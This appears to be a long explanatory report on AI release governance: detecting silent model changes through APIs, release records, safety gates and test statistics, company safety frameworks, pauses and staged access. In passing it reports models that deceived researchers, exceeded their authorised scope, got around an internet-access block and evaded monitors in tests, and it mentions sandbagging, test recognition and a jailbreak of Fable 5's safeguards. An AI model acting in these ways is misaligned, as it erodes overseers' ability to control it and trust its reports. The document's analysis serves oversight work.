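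The delusion study offers stronger evidence that a model changed while its name stayed the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, and found what they call a complete reversal in behaviour. The sample was small, and their two human graders agreed only moderately from turn to turn. Still, anyone who had read only the first result would have misjudged the model two months later. Developers can at least tell from the word "latest" that the model may change.

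Settings can also hide drift. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, in a model far smaller than the leading chatbots, so it is uncertain how often it happens in practice. But operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a test report that omits the reasoning setting does not fully identify the system tested.

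### Detecting a change through an API

Researchers have developed easier ways to detect that a model has changed without first working out how. *You've Changed* (2025) collects large samples of a model's text on different dates and compares them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples come from the same distribution. When several models handle requests, the method can also detect a shift in the proportion of text each one produces, which might reveal a change to the router that divides requests among them.

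A provider might try to cheat such tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a host falsely claiming to serve an open-weight model could recognise an unusual test query and send it to the genuine model. Audit queries therefore have to look like ordinary traffic.

Chauvin and colleagues detect model changes using log probabilities, the scores that some APIs return for the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). They sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but two on four Azure endpoints, one of which served GPT-4o. The OpenAI result is somewhat reassuring about the company's own API, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only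 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary scores.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, B3IT, that needs only the text of the reply. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. At temperature zero, the software should always choose the token with the highest score. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are practically tied, and rounding errors or server load can determine which one it chooses.

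Border inputs, where two tokens have nearly equal scores, are sensitive because a low temperature magnifies small differences. If the scores differ by Δ and the temperature is T, the higher-scoring token is e^(Δ/T) times as likely as the other. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.05 makes it about 148 times as likely. A slight change to the weights can therefore make one of two equally likely tokens almost certain to be chosen.

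The method has four steps.

1. **Search.** Send many short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature. Keep the ones that produce more than one first token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs in the study.
2. **Record a reference.** Choose five border inputs, send each one 50 times and note how often each first token appears.
3. **Check again.** Every hour or every day, send each of the five prompts three more times.
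4. **Compare.** Measure how far the new mix of tokens is from the reference, average this over the five prompts, and raise an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

The error rates depend on the number of prompts and samples. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely tokens, and the tester raises an alarm whenever a token from the reference fails to reappear. If the model hasn't changed, three new samples will all show the same token a quarter of the time, causing a false alarm. Ten new samples would reduce this to about 0.2%. With five such prompts and three samples each, the chance that every prompt shows only one token by luck is about one in a thousand.

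The tester is much less likely to miss a change if the update leaves only one of the two tokens. They would miss it only if all 50 reference samples had already contained that token, which has a probability of one in 2^50. Smaller changes are harder to detect.

In laboratory tests on nine open-weight models, B3IT reached an area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of detection, of 0.9. A changed model therefore had a 90% chance of producing a higher reading than an unchanged one, which does not mean that 90% of alarms are correct. Hourly monitoring at that level cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while the closest other text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88.

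Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which the host redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. For most of the others, nobody outside the companies knows whether the flagged change was real, so the false-alarm rate in live use can't be calculated.

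This kind of detection cannot identify what changed or whether the change matters. A harmless switch to new hardware may set off an alarm. A new filter that acts only on dangerous requests would probably go unnoticed, because random prompts never trigger it. A deployer can sensibly use such a detector to decide when to rerun its own safety tests.

Providers need monitoring too. Infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses in 2025, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs went undetected for weeks.

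### A release record

The provider and the deployer can avoid much of this investigation by recording what they release. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a system's configuration as its code, data, data transformations, weights, prompt and computing environment. Anyone who wants to reproduce past behaviour has to restore all of these.

The record below is for an imaginary bank that runs a help desk on another company's model. All the entries are invented.

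| Field | Example entry | What an investigator could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider's snapshot of 12 August 2026, pinned; temperature 0.3; reasoning on | Which model to test again, and with what settings |
| Prompt | Help-desk prompt 41, full text and hash | Whether the bank's own instructions caused the answer |
| Filters | Bank's payments filter 7, blocks at 0.80; provider's filter version unknown | Whether a filter missed the answer or was switched off |
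| Router | Rule set 12; fee questions go to the pinned model, the rest to a smaller one (identifier attached) | Which model replied |
| Tools and retrieval | Account lookup 3, read-only; fee documents as of 13 October | Whether the model misread a correct document or repeated an outdated one |
| Evaluation | Test set 9, run on 14 October on this exact configuration; all replies saved | Whether anyone had tested for the fault, and what they saw |
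| Date | 10% of customers from 09:00 UTC on 15 October; everyone from 19 October | Which version was live at the time of a complaint |
| Approver | Head of digital service; reasons and known faults attached | Who accepted the risk, and what they knew |

The evaluation entry should refer to one configuration. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommend that teams keep prompts under version control and retest them whenever the model changes. If the bank edits prompt 41 after the tests, the bank needs a new record, and someone has to decide whether the old results still apply.

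Suppose that on 17 October the help desk tells a customer that an overdraft carries no fee, and the bank then charges one. Only a tenth of customers had the new version that day, so the date alone doesn't show which version replied. The bank also needs to attach to every conversation the number of the record for the version used. With that number, an investigator can restore the prompt, settings and documents and ask the same question a hundred times. If the wrong answer appears in eight of the hundred replies, the fault is probably in the release. If it never appears, the investigator can look at the customer's earlier messages or at something the provider has changed since.

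If the bank had logged everything except the fee documents, the investigator could still establish which model and prompt were in use. But if the documents had changed since 17 October, a correct answer today would prove little. The bank might blame the model for an error in its own files, or correct the files and leave a fault in the model. If only the approver's name were missing, the investigator could still reproduce the error but would find it harder to learn why the bank had gone ahead.

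Even with a complete version record, the system might not give the same answer again, so the bank has to keep the original conversation, which may also become evidence in court. The bank cannot record the provider's hidden prompt or filter version unless the provider discloses them. Recording them as "unknown" is still useful because it shows the investigator what to ask the provider for.

The snapshot may also disappear. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days, according to Abraham and Bucknall. An investigator might have kept testing the model there, though possibly with different filters. Once the last host withdraws a model whose weights are not public, the replies saved from the original evaluation may be the only evidence left of how it behaved.

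## Setting a safety gate that can stop a release

A release record shows an investigator which version the provider tested and who approved it. A safety gate is harder to make work because it must stop the release when the test goes badly. By launch week, staff have worked on the product for months and a rival may be about to ship. People who choose the standard after seeing the result can justify a release after almost any result.

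Suppose a provider wants to be sure that a chatbot update won't encourage users to stop taking prescribed medicine. A safety gate that could stop the update even when there is pressure to release it would have five parts.

1. **Criteria written beforehand.** Before anyone has tested the new version, the provider writes down the failure rate it will accept, say one in 1,000 conversations in which a user talks about stopping a medicine.
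2. **A measurable test.** The provider runs 3,000 such conversations, and graders mark them against a written definition of failure.
3. **A named decision-maker outside the product team.** The head of safety signs, and that person's pay does not depend on the launch date.
4. **A default of "no".** If the test crashes, or the graders haven't finished by launch day, the update does not ship.
5. **A recorded reason for any exception.** A chief executive who overrules the head of safety has to write down why, and for how long.

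When a fault is hard to count, the provider can base the gate on human judgement and set the rule beforehand. For example, the rule could let any one of five doctors who read the transcripts block the update.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that AI companies follow a similar order: set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the companies' own policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the shared elements include conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, and some form of oversight.

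### Capability thresholds

Company gates for severe risks are usually based on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company must have certain safeguards before going further. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) calls such rules "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, then the company won't release it until its safeguards reliably prevent this.

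OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at Critical could open new routes. OpenAI applies the levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI).

A company can still release a model that reaches a high risk level. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but still offered it to paying ChatGPT users in November 2026. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was also the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

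The strictness of the gate therefore depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group is not a product team, but the executives who decide are also responsible for revenue. "Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so two honest reviewers could disagree about the same evidence.

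The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's stated reason was that its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical labels in November.

A capability test also has to draw out a model's full ability. A dangerous model will look harmless if the testers word their requests badly or allow too few attempts. OpenAI is studying "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on purpose.

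### Safety cases and reviews between stages

A capability threshold determines when a company needs safeguards. To show that those safeguards work, the company can write a safety case, as the aviation and nuclear industries already do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk".

The writer starts with a claim, such as "this update will not lead users to give up prescribed medicine", then breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The smaller claims might be that the model rarely encourages people to stop taking their medicine, that the test conversations resemble real ones, and that staff would notice a problem quickly and could roll the update back within a day. A reviewer looks for the weakest of these claims. If nobody has compared the test conversations with real ones,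 3,000 good results show only how the model behaves in the test.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a model inside or outside the company.

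OpenAI described its deployment gates in November 2026. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Reviewers consider whether the model and its safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will have access to. OpenAI has also started to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, which it says slows its releases. The company writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which is weaker than requiring it to review them.

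The review before internal use covers a risk that a gate at public release would miss. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A model like that may never reach a public-release gate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

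### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If the provider in the medical example runs its 3,000 conversations and finds no failures, the update could still be faulty. A short calculation gives a plausible upper limit on its failure rate.

If the true failure rate is p, a single conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

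(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound is 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000.

If a million users a day ask the chatbot about stopping a medicine, it could fail nearly 1,000 times a day and still be consistent with the provider's test result. A rarer flaw that does harm in one conversation out of 100,000 has a 97% chance of producing no failures in 3,000 trials. The provider would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule it out with the same confidence.

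A gate that allows no failures also stops many good versions. An update that fails once in 5,000 conversations has one-fifth of the failure rate the standard allows, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A larger test that allows a few failures gives the same protection against bad versions and passes more of the good ones.

| Test | Chance of passing if the update fails once in 1,000 | Chance of passing if it fails once in 5,000 |
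|---|---|---|
| 3,000 trials, no failures allowed | 5% | 55% |
| 10,600 trials, up to five failures allowed | 5% | 98% |

Repeating the test until the update passes defeats the purpose. Suppose an update fails once in 1,000 conversations, and after each failed test the engineers make a change that has no effect and try again with fresh conversations. The update has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The gate's rules therefore have to limit the number of attempts or require a larger test after each failure.

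### When the test does not resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the same mix of conversations as real use. A provider can easily break both assumptions without noticing.

Testers often write a few scenarios and have software reword them. If the 3,000 conversations are 30 scenarios in 100 wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the provider has run only 30 trials. The upper bound is then nearly 10% instead of 0.1%.

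The mix of conversations in the test matters even more. Suppose the model never fails in short conversations but fails in 10% of those that run past 50 turns, and 2% of real conversations are that long. The real failure rate is then 0.2%, twice the bound, but a test made up of short conversations would find no failures, even with three million trials.

Something similar happened with the long-running OpenAI model whose failures were discovered only during internal use, when staff gave it extended, open-ended tasks, including mathematical research. According to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI concluded that the persistence that let the model work for so long also gave it more opportunities to do things users had not wanted.

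The bound is also weaker if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, and recognises nine tests out of ten, only about 300 of the 3,000 conversations carry any information about real use, and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. The provider rarely knows which of these situations it is in. OpenAI's September guidelines suggest tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting a rate of recognition that is enough on its own to block further progress.

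Providers can also build tests from real conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which it had applied to about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. AI Brief (2026) reports that the method made models less likely to recognise that they were being evaluated, and that its median error was a factor of 1.5. If it predicted 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, the true figure would be between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time. A provider using such a forecast should therefore want the predicted rate to be well below its limit. These are OpenAI's own figures, and past conversations can't reveal much about how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

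### The gate that Anthropic moved

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other companies followed with similar frameworks. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with stronger safeguards than the last, and Anthropic promised to hold back any model it found too risky until those safeguards were in place.

The company has loosened the policy more than once. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with only part of that definition published. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that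 the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to that level. It asked what a commitment means "if it can be walked back without public scrutiny", but Anthropic had published a marked-up copy of the changes.

The February 2026 rewrite went further and in effect lets Anthropic release a model it has classed as dangerous if competitors have already released models of comparable risk, according to TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). A spokeswoman said that "the policy environment has shifted towards prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", while discussion of safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level. Anthropic said it was still committed to industry-leading standards, and published a "frontier safety roadmap".

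A reasonable argument for such a rule is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model adds less harm than the first. But the second model may be easier to misuse, or available to people the first one excluded. The rule also lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone, and two companies with the same rule could each cite the other to justify a release.

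Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but with more conditions. These conditions at least require OpenAI to leave a record: it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

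Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case review before external launch. The company also extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. As written, this policy is closer to OpenAI's reviews between stages than to Anthropic's new policy.

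Karnofsky had argued in 2024 that people should expect revisions. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so he favoured rough early commitments that companies would try out, find problems with and improve. He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. His argument is a good defence of changing a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a weaker defence of the February rewrite, since Anthropic's stated reasons concerned competition and politics rather than new evidence about the risks.

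### What the companies stopped in autumn 2026

Seven months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had overstepped its authorised scope. The company had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement in working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests.

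Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model also fell short in how it reported its work to users. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Jain described a trade-off: a model that gives up at the first obstacle is lazy, but one that pushes on may do things nobody has permitted. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The gate stopped the release even though the model had improved in a way customers would notice, which is when a gate is most useful. But Jain's statement gave no figure for the standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI had set the standard beforehand.

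Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay set out two decisions that news reports often merged. Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which Amodei wrote were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It would also delay the pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, to better protect that model's weights and improve its alignment.

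| What the company stopped | Reason | State at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its authorisation and reported poorly on its work | Cancelled; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | On 20 September a model in training got around a block on internet access | Over after 11 days |
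| Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | In force, with no end date announced |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Security of the weights, and alignment | Start moved from November to January 2027, or later if progress is too slow |

The 11-day figure comes from OpenAI's November account, as IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported it.

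Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's pause is significant. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its stock market filing of 26 October. It had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

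The shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may account for only part of the rise.

The essay gives a specific fault and a condition for lifting the pause on releases, which is more than many companies give when they delay a product, but it doesn't include a test that an outsider could check. Anthropic had used something closer to such a test internally that summer, when it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If Anthropic published such criteria for the classifiers, outsiders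 could judge whether it had ended the pause because the classifiers had improved or because a competitor had shipped.

### Gates required by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress take part of this decision away from the companies. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, or passed a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures, the authorities could follow a set procedure to stop its release, training or internal use. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)).

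Amodei also considered slowing AI by limiting the computing power that companies may use for research. He prefers blocking models that lack safeguards, because a company can then move faster by making its technology safer, which it could not do under a limit on computing power.

He had set out an earlier version in June. It covered tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and was modelled on aircraft certification, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That month, President Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful models before release, according to Channels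 TV.

A law could still allow releases by default and give an agency only the power to block them, in which case a model could be released before a slow agency acted. Aircraft designs need approval first, so a slow regulator delays the aircraft. A law that copied aviation would make each release wait for its test results, and would need a deadline so that the agency could not delay a harmless model indefinitely.

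Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that the plan relies on the regulator's good behaviour. Quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that the large laboratories, with their "armies of lawyers", would write the rules and shut out newcomers. The June thresholds would exempt most start-ups, which weakens the complaint about newcomers until one of them grows large enough to compete, but the thresholds don't address the regulator's behaviour. An agency that publishes its criteria and reasons is harder to capture than one that negotiates in private, but it would still need experts, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate.

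Others worry that a gate would help China catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, and his essay proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. If each wait delayed American progress by a full three months and Chinese developers never paused, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. This is close to the worst case, since companies could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls on chips. The case for a gate therefore depends partly on how well those controls work.

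Testing also costs money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that OpenAI's extra monitoring will reduce margins, lengthen release cycles and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. OpenAI has said it won't pass the cost directly to customers. A legal requirement would at least impose similar costs on its rivals, so the most careful company wouldn't be the only one paying. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, would let the companies handle any safety risks themselves and thinks the warnings are "becoming a panic".

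Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports mandatory testing but points out that the major laboratories already test their models, and asks who would decide whether a risk report was good enough. A company acting in bad faith could produce a report that met every formal requirement. Lawmakers could address part of this problem by specifying in the rule what result counts as a failure and what the company must then stop doing.

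## Widening access in stages

After a system passes its safety gate, the provider must decide who gets it first. Most providers start with their own staff and then give access to wider groups. At each step they see less of how people use the system and find it harder to withdraw it.

### The access ladder

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted (people type into a website), API, downloadable, and fully open. A fully open release includes the training data and other components as well as the weights. More open releases let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but give its developer less control over the risks. Solaiman treats who may use a model separately. For example, a company can open a hosted model to everyone, or let only approved researchers download a model.

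The ladder below divides the middle of this gradient into steps a chatbot company might take. These steps are partly inferred from how such services work.

| Who has access | What the provider can observe | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Every session, and it can ask the person what happened | Access, at once |
| Outside testers | Their reports, and usually their sessions | Access, but not what they have learned |
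| Selected organisations | What each organisation does, as far as the contract allows logging | One organisation's access, or everyone's |
| Developers with a rate-limited API | Requests and replies, but often not who is using the developer's product | A developer's access, or the number of requests allowed |
| Paying users | Conversations, tied to a payment method | An account, a feature or the whole version |
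| Everyone | Conversations, with little idea of who is typing | The same, though a banned user can open a new account |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Download counts, and whatever people discuss in public | Nothing |

A provider sees this much only if it keeps the data and reviews it. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The company acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks in its dealings with customers. Restricted access can also spread beyond approved users, since they can share a password or a screen, as Solaiman points out.

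### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, was the first prominent language model released in stages. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It trained the model in four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (weights), in February 2019. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November.

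Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, between releases, OpenAI staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had written working code. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May.

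OpenAI also gave researchers at four institutions access to the larger models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had continued from a real *New York Times* opening. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real articles, though the researchers had hand-picked the most readable samples. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller gap between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. This was useful evidence for the November decision because it suggested that the final release would add less risk than the August one.

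The monitoring was weaker evidence because people ran GPT-2 on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it and had to rely on what they said in public. Finding no evidence of misuse therefore mostly ruled out clumsy misuse by people who discuss their plans on forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that criminal groups and governments were much harder to observe.

Some critics called the staged release a publicity stunt, since announcing a model may be too dangerous to publish makes it sound impressive. OpenAI's monitoring gives the complaint some support, because the company attributed the talk of misuse to media attention after the announcement. Others called the delay futile because anyone competent could build the same model. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University replicated GPT-2 independently. Connor Leahy, in Munich, decided not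 to publish his version after talking to researchers, but the Brown group released a similar model, partly to prove it could be done.

The delay could therefore only provide time, some of which researchers used to study how to detect machine-written text. Alongside the largest model, OpenAI published a detector that was about 95% accurate. Nobody knows how much harm the delay prevented. OpenAI had seen no large-scale misuse by November, but that is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with it having been unnecessary.

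### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic faced a more serious version of the problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use an early version widely on 24 February. It had not held such a review for any earlier model. Outside groups, including government organisations, then tested it.

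On 7 April Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. Before it released other models of that class at scale, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

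On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its post *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 passes requests about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model now because it felt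 more confident in those safeguards.

Anthropic had clearly been working on the safeguards before 2 June. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them in the month before launch, and testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. But it had never published a figure the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards met Anthropic's condition that week or Anthropic settled for less.

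On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

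In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not trigger the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. This finding is a good argument against treating the bypass as an emergency, though it comes from the company with the most to lose from the suspension.

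Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

The suspension confirmed that a provider can withdraw a hosted model almost immediately, but Anthropic could not remove one group of users without removing the rest. Providers should decide before launch which groups they might have to cut off, and whether they are willing to collect the personal information needed to identify them.

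### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. On 3 September it began releasing the model, starting with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

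OpenAI staged some of Astra's functions separately, so users can have different levels of access to the same model at the same time. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers can use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Defenders will get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more requests.

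According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's work with tools outside the company and can stop an action that looks unauthorised. OpenAI can therefore learn more from a wide release than it could with GPT-2, but the monitors can also interrupt legitimate work. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

| Release | Who got access | Stated condition for the next step |
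|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, February 2019 | Anyone, as a download | Analysis of risks and benefits, with no threshold |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs |
| Mythos Preview, 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once each met security requirements | "Highly robust safeguards" for general access |
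| Fable 5, 9 June | The public | None, as this was the general release |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Existing Mythos Preview users | A broader programme "soon", in coordination with the US government |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Daybreak Access organisations, then paying users and API developers | None published for the move to paying users |
| Astra's strongest cyber functions | A small group of testers | None measurable before the move to Daybreak Blue |

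### How large a stage has to be

A provider needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once, where p is the probability that the harm occurs in any one conversation (the rule of three). For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the provider needs about 300,000.

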